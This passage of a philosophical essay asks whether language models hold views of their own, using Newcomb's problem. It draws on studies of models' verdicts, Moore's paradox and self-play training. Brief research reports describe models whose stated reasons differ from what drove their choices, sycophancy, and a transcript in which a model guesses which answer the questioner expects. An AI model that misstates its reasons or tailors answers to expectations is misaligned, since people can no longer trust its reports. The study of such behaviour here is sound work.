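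Others have replied by looking for a second feature that can vary. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some versions of expressivism have the necessary structure. He builds on a theory with two attitudes, one directed at the other, as Makins (2021) explains in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*. A one-boxer might disapprove of taking both boxes and also favour disapproving of it. The strength of one attitude could represent importance, and the strength of the other certitude. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, describes a problem for theories that measure certitude by relative strength of motivation, including one he used to hold. Falling in love makes some desires much stronger, and so makes the others relatively weaker. On such a theory, a one-boxer who fell in love might become less sure about Newcomb's problem.

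Makins thinks ordinary attitudes already have enough structure, because people can be ambivalent. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius passes some corpses and strongly wants both to look and to turn away. A single scale from "for" to "against" would put him in the middle, with people who don't care. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that they can separate the two cases by measuring positive and negative attitudes independently. Doubt about R could likewise be a pull toward each choice. In a model, the two pulls would be ambivalence only if one subject had both.

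Ridge's own, simpler reply is that expressivists can explain credence in terms of betting, as many cognitivists do. If he is right, we could measure a credence in R on either theory by varying the amount in the clear box. Expressivists would still have to say what it is to win a bet on a basic norm, but Ridge points out that cognitivists have the same difficulty.

### Looking at the question to find out what one thinks

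Whichever theory is right, people normally find out whether they accept R in a distinctive way, by considering whether R is true. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war has to consider the same things as someone asked whether there will be one. She thinks about armies and treaties, and doesn't examine herself. Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Philosophers call the question "Do I believe it?" *transparent* to the question "Is it true?" because one answers the first by answering the second.

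So when the historian asks herself whether she believes R, she should think about the boxes. She could also try to predict her answer from the fact that she comes from a department of two-boxers and that people with her training usually end up agreeing with them. She might conclude that she will probably favour two boxes. That forecast could be very accurate, but she still wouldn't have made up her mind. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows almost for certain what the chooser will do, but the chooser still has to choose, even if she reads the forecast.

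Moran was particularly interested in cases where the two methods give different answers. A patient in psychoanalysis may accept, on good evidence, that she has some belief about her family, yet be unable to endorse it when she thinks about her family directly. She knows about the belief much as her analyst does. Moran calls this *theoretical* self-knowledge and contrasts it with *avowing* a belief, which involves taking responsibility for its truth.

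Suppose a model's answer to "Do you believe R?" is a prediction of what a speaker like it would say. If the text so far presents the speaker as a helpful AI assistant, the model predicts the answer such assistants tend to give. The prediction depends on evidence about the speaker, as the historian's forecast depended on her department. It might describe the speaker correctly, but the model can make it without determining whether one-boxing is rational.

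Agreement between a model's answers to "Is R true?" and "Do you believe R?" is weak evidence that the model has a credence of its own. Authors who say that one-boxing is rational usually also say that they believe it, so a model that only predicts authors would learn to give matching answers. Arguments about one-boxing may also change both of that model's answers, because they change what authors say.

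### What a sincere assertion commits one to

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence isn't a contradiction, since people forget things and both halves could be true. Someone else could also say the same of the speaker without absurdity. The usual explanation of *Moore's paradox* is that a speaker who sincerely asserts something presents herself as believing it. Here she presents herself as believing that she went to the pictures, then denies that she believes it.

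"One-boxing is rational, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd in the same way. An expressivist can explain this too, since the speaker expresses acceptance of a norm and then denies that she accepts it. The absurdity disappears if the first half is a detached statement. A lecturer who has just set out evidential decision theory could say, "So the rational choice is one box, but I don't believe that", and her students would understand that the first half was spoken from the theory's point of view.

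A chatbot might write, "One-boxing is the rational choice, although as an AI I have no beliefs." This is a version of Moore's sentence, and it could well be true. But if the second half is correct, the model can't be sincerely asserting the first half in the ordinary sense. Either the recommendation is less than an assertion, or the disclaimer is wrong, perhaps because training taught the model to add it whether or not it is true.

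### Moore's paradox in language models

In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues reported the first test of how language models handle the paradox. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. Each model answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning.

The researchers chose 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences ("but that's okay") most often and the contradictions ("but it isn't") least often, with Moore's sentences ("but I don't believe that") in between. People show the same order, and Claude Haiku with reasoning was the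 only model that didn't.

A model could get this right by memorising that sentences of a certain form are bad, so Zheng and colleagues ran two checks. First, they reworded the sentences or inserted other claims in the middle, which didn't raise acceptance in any model family. Then they kept the words but changed the setting, so that a teacher had asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin read out "The side gate is closed" and added "but I don't believe that". This change raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning and by 40 without it, far more than it did for the ordinary sentences. So the judgements depended on whether Robin was asserting the claim.

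The second part of the study tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say different things in 12 situations. It also rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. If a model reasons about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should match. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is so, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like a person who has seen good safety tests for a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. Most of the models ruled out Moore's sentence here and predicted that Robin would say the claim was false. But given Moore's sentence, many of the same models rated this situation as possible.

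Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering. When a model didn't expect Robin to say Moore's sentence in a situation, it still counted that situation as a possible source of the sentence 27% to 58% of the time, depending on the model family. This may be because, when there was no special context, 70% of the chains of reasoning stated a rule about assertion or named Moore's paradox, and then rejected the sentence. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku brought up the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although the context gave Robin a way to mean it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that what the models have picked up is apparently that such sentences are bad, rather than what a speaker has to believe in order to assert something. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial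 models may behave differently.

In Hart's terms, the models know the rule of assertion roughly as an external observer would. But the study tested only their judgements about Robin. A person can follow the rule while explaining it badly, as most people who have never heard of Moore do, and a good liar can understand it very well while breaking it. To learn whether a model's own statements about R are sincere, researchers would have to examine what it does after making them.

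### Learning one's own view by watching oneself

The contrast between considering a question and predicting oneself may overstate how often people do the former. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that we often infer our attitudes from our behaviour, as an observer would, especially when we have little other evidence. For example, someone asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he must, since he is always eating it. Similarly, the person on the skywalk notices that she keeps stepping back and concludes that she doesn't believe the glass is safe.

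Many opinions about Newcomb's problem may be like this. A philosopher who always takes one box in classroom demonstrations might decide that she must be a one-boxer, though she hasn't thought about the arguments for years. She has discovered a view she already had, so it would be too strict to say that she doesn't believe R. She can still think about the boxes again and change her mind, despite her record, if the case for two-boxing now convinces her.

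An experimenter could test a model for the same ability by forging a record of its past answers. Suppose the model recommends taking one box, and the experimenter then shows it a hundred invented conversations in which it recommended taking two. The record is evidence about the speaker but contains no argument about the boxes. If the model now says it believes two-boxing is rational, it is probably predicting itself. If it still says it believes one-boxing is rational, and gives reasons, its answer depends on more than evidence about the speaker.

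People don't reliably pass this kind of test. In 2012 the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of participants' answers about moral issues, then asked them to explain their positions. Most accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it. So a model that followed the forged record might still have had a view of R, perhaps a weak one.

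## What models do when asked for their own verdict

Most chatbots recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. This is their *verdict*, the answer they give when asked what is rational rather than what others think. The most common opinion among philosophers is to take both boxes, so the chatbots are not simply repeating it. Researchers have also changed a model's verdict by training it on games that contained no philosophy.

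### Verdicts unlike the philosophers'

For *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blogger asked the leading chatbots "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" with web search turned off. All of them chose one box. When the post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cautioned that this was a single sample. According to another comment there, GPT-4o correctly answered no when asked whether someone who uses causal decision theory would one-box. It could therefore state what that theory requires, whatever it recommended when the question named no theory.

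In a larger test in August 2026, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct. Both chose functional decision theory every time. A model that chose it 97% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of choosing it in all 100 samples, so the true rates are probably above 97%.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has in effect already run the procedure, so the theory recommends taking one box. It doesn't recommend giving up smoking in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't run anyone's decision procedure. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the major models give the same two answers ("thirder" refers to a separate probability puzzle).

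The philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, narrowly overall and by a wide margin among decision theorists. The survey didn't ask which decision theory they accepted, but anyone who accepts functional decision theory should take one box. Post-trained models tend to give the most common answer every time, but that can't explain the models' verdicts here if the population is philosophers.

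Predicting what authors believe could explain the models' verdicts if the population being predicted is different. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. People connected with the forum have written a great deal about Newcomb's problem and helped develop functional decision theory. A model that learned about the problem largely from their writing, and always gave the most common answer, would choose one box every time without having any view of R.

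*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests other explanations. Training may favour the habits of thought that lead to one-boxing because they also help a model with other tasks, or the models may agree because one-boxing is right. Unanimous answers fit all of these explanations, so they can't help us choose between them.

Models also agree with one another on questions far from decision theory. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models and found that they often agreed where philosophers don't, for example in favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn hesitates to call these answers beliefs, because models may be playing a persona and may change their answers under pressure. The wording of a question can also lead a model to play a persona. For *How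 different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, the experimenter asked models how they would answer if they had opinions, and a model can answer that question by making opinions up.

Models also produce unusually similar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares human and machine contributions to six debates published after the models' training data ended. Within a debate, 84.0% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. Even with prompts designed to produce more variety, the models produced only 53.8% of the distinct human arguments. Some of the agreement about the boxes may therefore come from a general lack of variety in models' output rather than from a particular judgement about R.

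### A reward for defecting against a copy

The August researchers mainly wanted to know whether training could change a model's verdict. They had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play a game against copies of itself. Each copy chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the model's own score.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
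| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

This *twin prisoner's dilemma* is Newcomb's problem in another form. If we add one point to every score, defecting always earns you one point, like the money in the clear box. The copy's cooperation earns you two more, like the money in the opaque box. A causal theorist defects because defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does. One-boxers generally cooperate because a copy with the same weights and instructions will probably make the same choice.

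The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each copy names a colour, and a warm colour counts as cooperating. None of the versions used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. Some versions gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2, which strengthens the temptation to defect and makes the game a less exact match for Newcomb's problem.

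For each version, the training program collected 16 responses from Kimi and gave each one its average score against the other 15. It then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate and 4 defect.

- A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) ÷ 15, or about 0.47.
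- A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.6.

The group's average is 0.75, so the program reinforces the defectors and discourages the cooperators. The same thing happens in any mixed group, so defection spreads, even though each response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The program doesn't penalise this decline because it compares responses only with others in the same group. If all 16 make the same choice, there is no difference to reinforce.

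This way of scoring is much like causal decision theory. It compares how cooperating and defecting do against a nearly fixed set of opponents, as a two-boxer compares taking one box with taking both, holding the contents fixed. The program's comparison leaves out the difference one-boxers care about, which is between a world where all the copies cooperate and one where they all defect.

### How far the change spread

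In a sample from the first of 70 training steps, Kimi went back and forth about the market stall, then held its price because the copy would do the same. In a sample from the last step, it noted that the copy might be reasoning identically, but concluded that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did.

The change extended beyond the game. Across 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When the original Kimi preferred a different theory, it usually chose functional decision theory or a closely related theory, and seldom evidential decision theory.

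The researchers also used a published benchmark with 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory. Each answer can agree with the evidential theory only, the causal theory only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from evidential-only to causal-only, and 2 had moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 came from questions about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved stag hunts (games in which cooperating helps only if others cooperate too), and 3 were abstract. On the benchmark's questions that have correct answers, the trained model scored just under 90%, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the changes.

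Three further questions produced a less tidy pattern.

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that game? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users favour one box about nine to one, do you agree more with the evidential or the causal theory? | Causal | 11.8% | 25.4% |

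Most people on LessWrong think one should cooperate with a copy. Someone who knows this but thinks cooperating is irrational should answer "yes" to both of the first two questions. The trained Kimi almost always said "yes" to the first and never to the second.

### A new opinion or a new speaker

The rewards contained no information about what philosophers or anyone else thinks of Newcomb's problem. If Kimi's verdict were a forecast of philosophers' opinions, we would not expect the training to change it. The verdict changed a good deal, which is evidence that it comes from something other than a forecast of those opinions.

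However, the rewards contained no evidence about R either. The program would have pushed Kimi toward causal decision theory even if one-boxing is rational, because it reinforces defection in every mixed group. A one-boxer could add that the training moved the copies from a good result toward a bad one. If Kimi had a credence in R, the training changed it roughly as a drug might, without supplying an argument. Such a change can show that the verdict is separate from a forecast, but not that the verdict responds to reasons.

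A rival explanation is that the training changed which speaker Kimi predicts. Human writers who defend defecting against a copy are usually causal theorists, so a model that has learned to produce an assistant who defects might also give that assistant a causal theorist's other opinions. If the assistant is a causal theorist with probability 10% before training and 34% afterwards, and each type of speaker always names its own theory, then Kimi becomes 3.4 times as likely to call the causal theory correct, even though each type's views are the same as before. The role-play experiments make this explanation plausible, because narrow training also changed how a model behaved on many unrelated subjects in those experiments.

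The questions about LessWrong give this explanation some support. According to the researchers, when Kimi considered whether the forum's advice was irrational, it seemed to persuade itself that cooperation is rational. The forum's name may have made a one-boxer the more likely speaker, as the heading did in the earlier example. But the name might instead have reminded Kimi of arguments it still found convincing, or Kimi might have been reluctant to call a whole community irrational. When asked whether LessWrong users are systematically overconfident, Kimi answered "yes" 80 times in 100 before training and 58 times after, so it hadn't become hostile to the forum in general.

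An experimenter could test the name and the arguments separately, using some prompts that give the usual case for cooperating without its source and others that mention LessWrong without giving any case. Kimi would be responding to something that bears on R if the arguments alone restored the old verdict, but to a clue about the speaker if only the name did.

One transcript, from an earlier, experimental training run, shows how loosely a model's verdict can be connected to its estimate of opinion. In response to the question about the nine-to-one survey, Kimi cites figures from the 2009 survey of philosophers but incorrectly puts one-boxers ahead. Its reasoning then expresses doubt about the figures, concludes that the true numbers aren't needed, and chooses the causal theory on the grounds that popularity doesn't make a theory correct. That is a respectable reason to disregard a survey.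 But the researchers picked the transcript for its contrast with an earlier one, and it also contains repeated attempts to guess which answer the questioner expects.

### Asking for a verdict and a forecast

A better test would ask the model, before and after training, which choice is rational and, in separate conversations, what percentage of philosophers favour each one. Bourget and Chalmers collected both kinds of answer from philosophers. The August researchers didn't ask the model to forecast philosophers' views. Their closest question, about LessWrong, asked it to judge the community's advice rather than predict its opinions.

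Suppose a model recommends one box in 90% of conversations before training and 60% after. If it estimates both before and after that about 31% of philosophers are one-boxers, the training has changed its verdict but not its estimate of what philosophers believe. If the estimate falls from 31% to 10%, the training has probably changed the model's predictions of what people in general say. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because even a perfect reasoner treats her own view as some evidence about other people's.

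The survey results are public, so a model might remember them, and a remembered figure may stay the same whatever else changes. It would be safer to ask about a group that nobody has surveyed yet, such as this year's graduate students in economics, and then survey them. Researchers should also train a second copy with rewards for cooperating. If the two copies gave opposite verdicts but the same forecasts, it would be difficult to explain the result as a general side effect of training.

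Even this result could mean that the model is predicting a new speaker. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both quote a survey correctly, so a model that had started to predict a two-boxing assistant would also change its verdict and keep its forecast. Researchers could investigate this by having the model answer as various people whose views on the boxes it doesn't know, such as a nurse or a chess coach. If only the assistant's answers had changed, the training probably affected that one character. If everyone's answers had changed, the training may have affected how the model assesses the arguments, or it may have given every character the same new habit.

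### Imitating philosophers one at a time

The paired test needs a model that can forecast opinion reasonably well. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) tested a related skill. They used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist," concerned whether science describes the world as it really is. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that predates the survey's publication, impersonate each of the 535 participants and rate the same statements.

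The imitations' mean rating for a typical statement was close to the human mean, differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The physicists' result is more impressive because their prompts described only their field, experience and type of research. The philosophers' prompts named the position each one held, such as structural realism.

The model reproduced the spread of opinion much less accurately. Human ratings were often scattered across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. The standard deviation of the model's ratings was 14.7 points smaller than the human one for physicists and 12.2 points smaller for philosophers. If half of a group rates a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, the mean is 50, and 535 imitations that all rate it 50 would match the mean but miss the disagreement. The imitated participants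 were also more consistent than the real ones about whether they accepted scientific realism. Every prompt assigned a persona, so there is no verdict of the model's own to compare with these imitations.

Newer models have a similar weakness. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked how each philosopher would answer the 2020 survey questions. The philosophers' real answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance as the models' imitations. The models also exaggerated how closely a philosopher's views on different questions go together, and how much specialists in a field agree. Further training on real survey answers made one small model better at matching which views go together, but it reduced the variance of the model's answers from 0.042 to 0.028,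 further below the human figure of 0.062.

Some of this narrowing may come from the method. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so a model always gave its most probable answer. Suppose that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile are two-boxers, and that a model's probabilities match this. At a temperature of 0, the model would still answer as a two-boxer for all of them. A model can therefore imitate a divided group poorly even if it estimates the split well, so the paired test should have models give a percentage.

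### Training on an answer and a prediction

One recent training method does collect an answer and a prediction together. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt whatever opinion the user expresses. Their program sampled 64 responses to a true-or-false question after the user stated a view. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The program then scored the 64 responses as Prelec would score 64 people, without using the correct answer.

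Mytsyk and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion weights on 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. Before training, the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers. After training, it changed 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. This shows that training can make a model's answers depend less on one person's view without indicating which view is right. The effect on this test was smaller or absent in four other models of similar size.

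The reasons for the improvement are unclear. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the predictions, sycophancy fell nearly as much, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. The model gave the same answer to almost everything when they rewarded only the answers. They also point out that the method favours whatever the model already believes, so the training would preserve any mistaken beliefs.

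For R, the method has another drawback. The model has to predict what *people* would say, but the program compares the prediction with the model's own 64 responses. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how well the model's responses stand in for people's. The two may be close on factual questions. But suppose that all 64 responses choose one box. A response that correctly predicts that 31% of philosophers choose one box would get a prediction score of ln 0.31, about −1.17, while one that predicts 99% would get about −0.01. The training would teach the model to predict its own responses instead of other people's, which would erase the difference that the paired test is meant to measure.

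### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Models usually give reasons for their verdicts, but Freedman and Toni give some grounds for caution about using those reasons to tell whether a verdict rests on the arguments or on opinion. They had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes like safety and efficacy. From hundreds of choices, they estimated how much each attribute influenced a model's choices. These estimates predicted the model's choices on new pairs 80.4% of the time, so the choices were fairly systematic. But the attribute the model named as most important had the most estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

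Some of these mismatches were near ties. In the quarter of cases where the top attribute led by the most, the model named a different one only 11.0% of the time. The remaining mismatches seem to be real errors about what drove the choice. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the estimated one, and removed each from the description in turn. Removing the estimated attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. They conclude that the models have at most a weak kind of belief, limited to the decision at hand, and that their explanations describe it imperfectly.

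The same approach would work for Newcomb's problem. A model that recommends taking one box often cites the predictor's accuracy as the reason. An experimenter can lower that accuracy to 50%, where even evidential reasoning favours taking both boxes. If the model then switches to two boxes, the accuracy probably influenced its original recommendation. If it still recommends one box and cites the predictor's accuracy, it is more likely repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle.
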